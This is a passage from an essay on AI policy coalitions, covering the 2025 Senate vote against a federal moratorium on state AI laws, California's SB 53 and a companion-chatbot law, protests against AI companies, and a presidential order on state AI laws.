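The clearest success so far was blocking a 2025 attempt by Republicans in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. The proposal threatened laws on child safety, musicians' voices, discrimination and catastrophic risk, so people with different worries had the same reason to oppose it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise that would have exempted some laws on children and artists, then abandoned it because she thought it protected them too weakly. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

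The vote left states free to pass laws about catastrophe, and California did so that September. Its law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Two weeks later the governor signed a separate law requiring companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The alliance had protected the states' right to pass both laws, but SB 53 did not develop from the chatbot law. It was a weaker successor to a bill the governor had vetoed in 2024, before Garcia's lawsuit made chatbot deaths widely known. Those deaths may have made legislators more willing to regulate AI, but the weaker bill was also much easier to accept.

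Joint protests have produced fewer known results. The London march of February 2026 led to no known law or change in company policy. The following month, protesters rallied against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes AI-generated coverage that illustrated the event with a picture of a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". Coverage can replace a protest's grievance with a different one even when campaigners don't.

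Opponents of regulation can also try to divide these alliances. When President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he made exceptions for child safety and data centres, two of the most popular causes that campaigners against AI catastrophe could borrow. That gave a parent who wanted only a law on chatbots less reason to fight the order.
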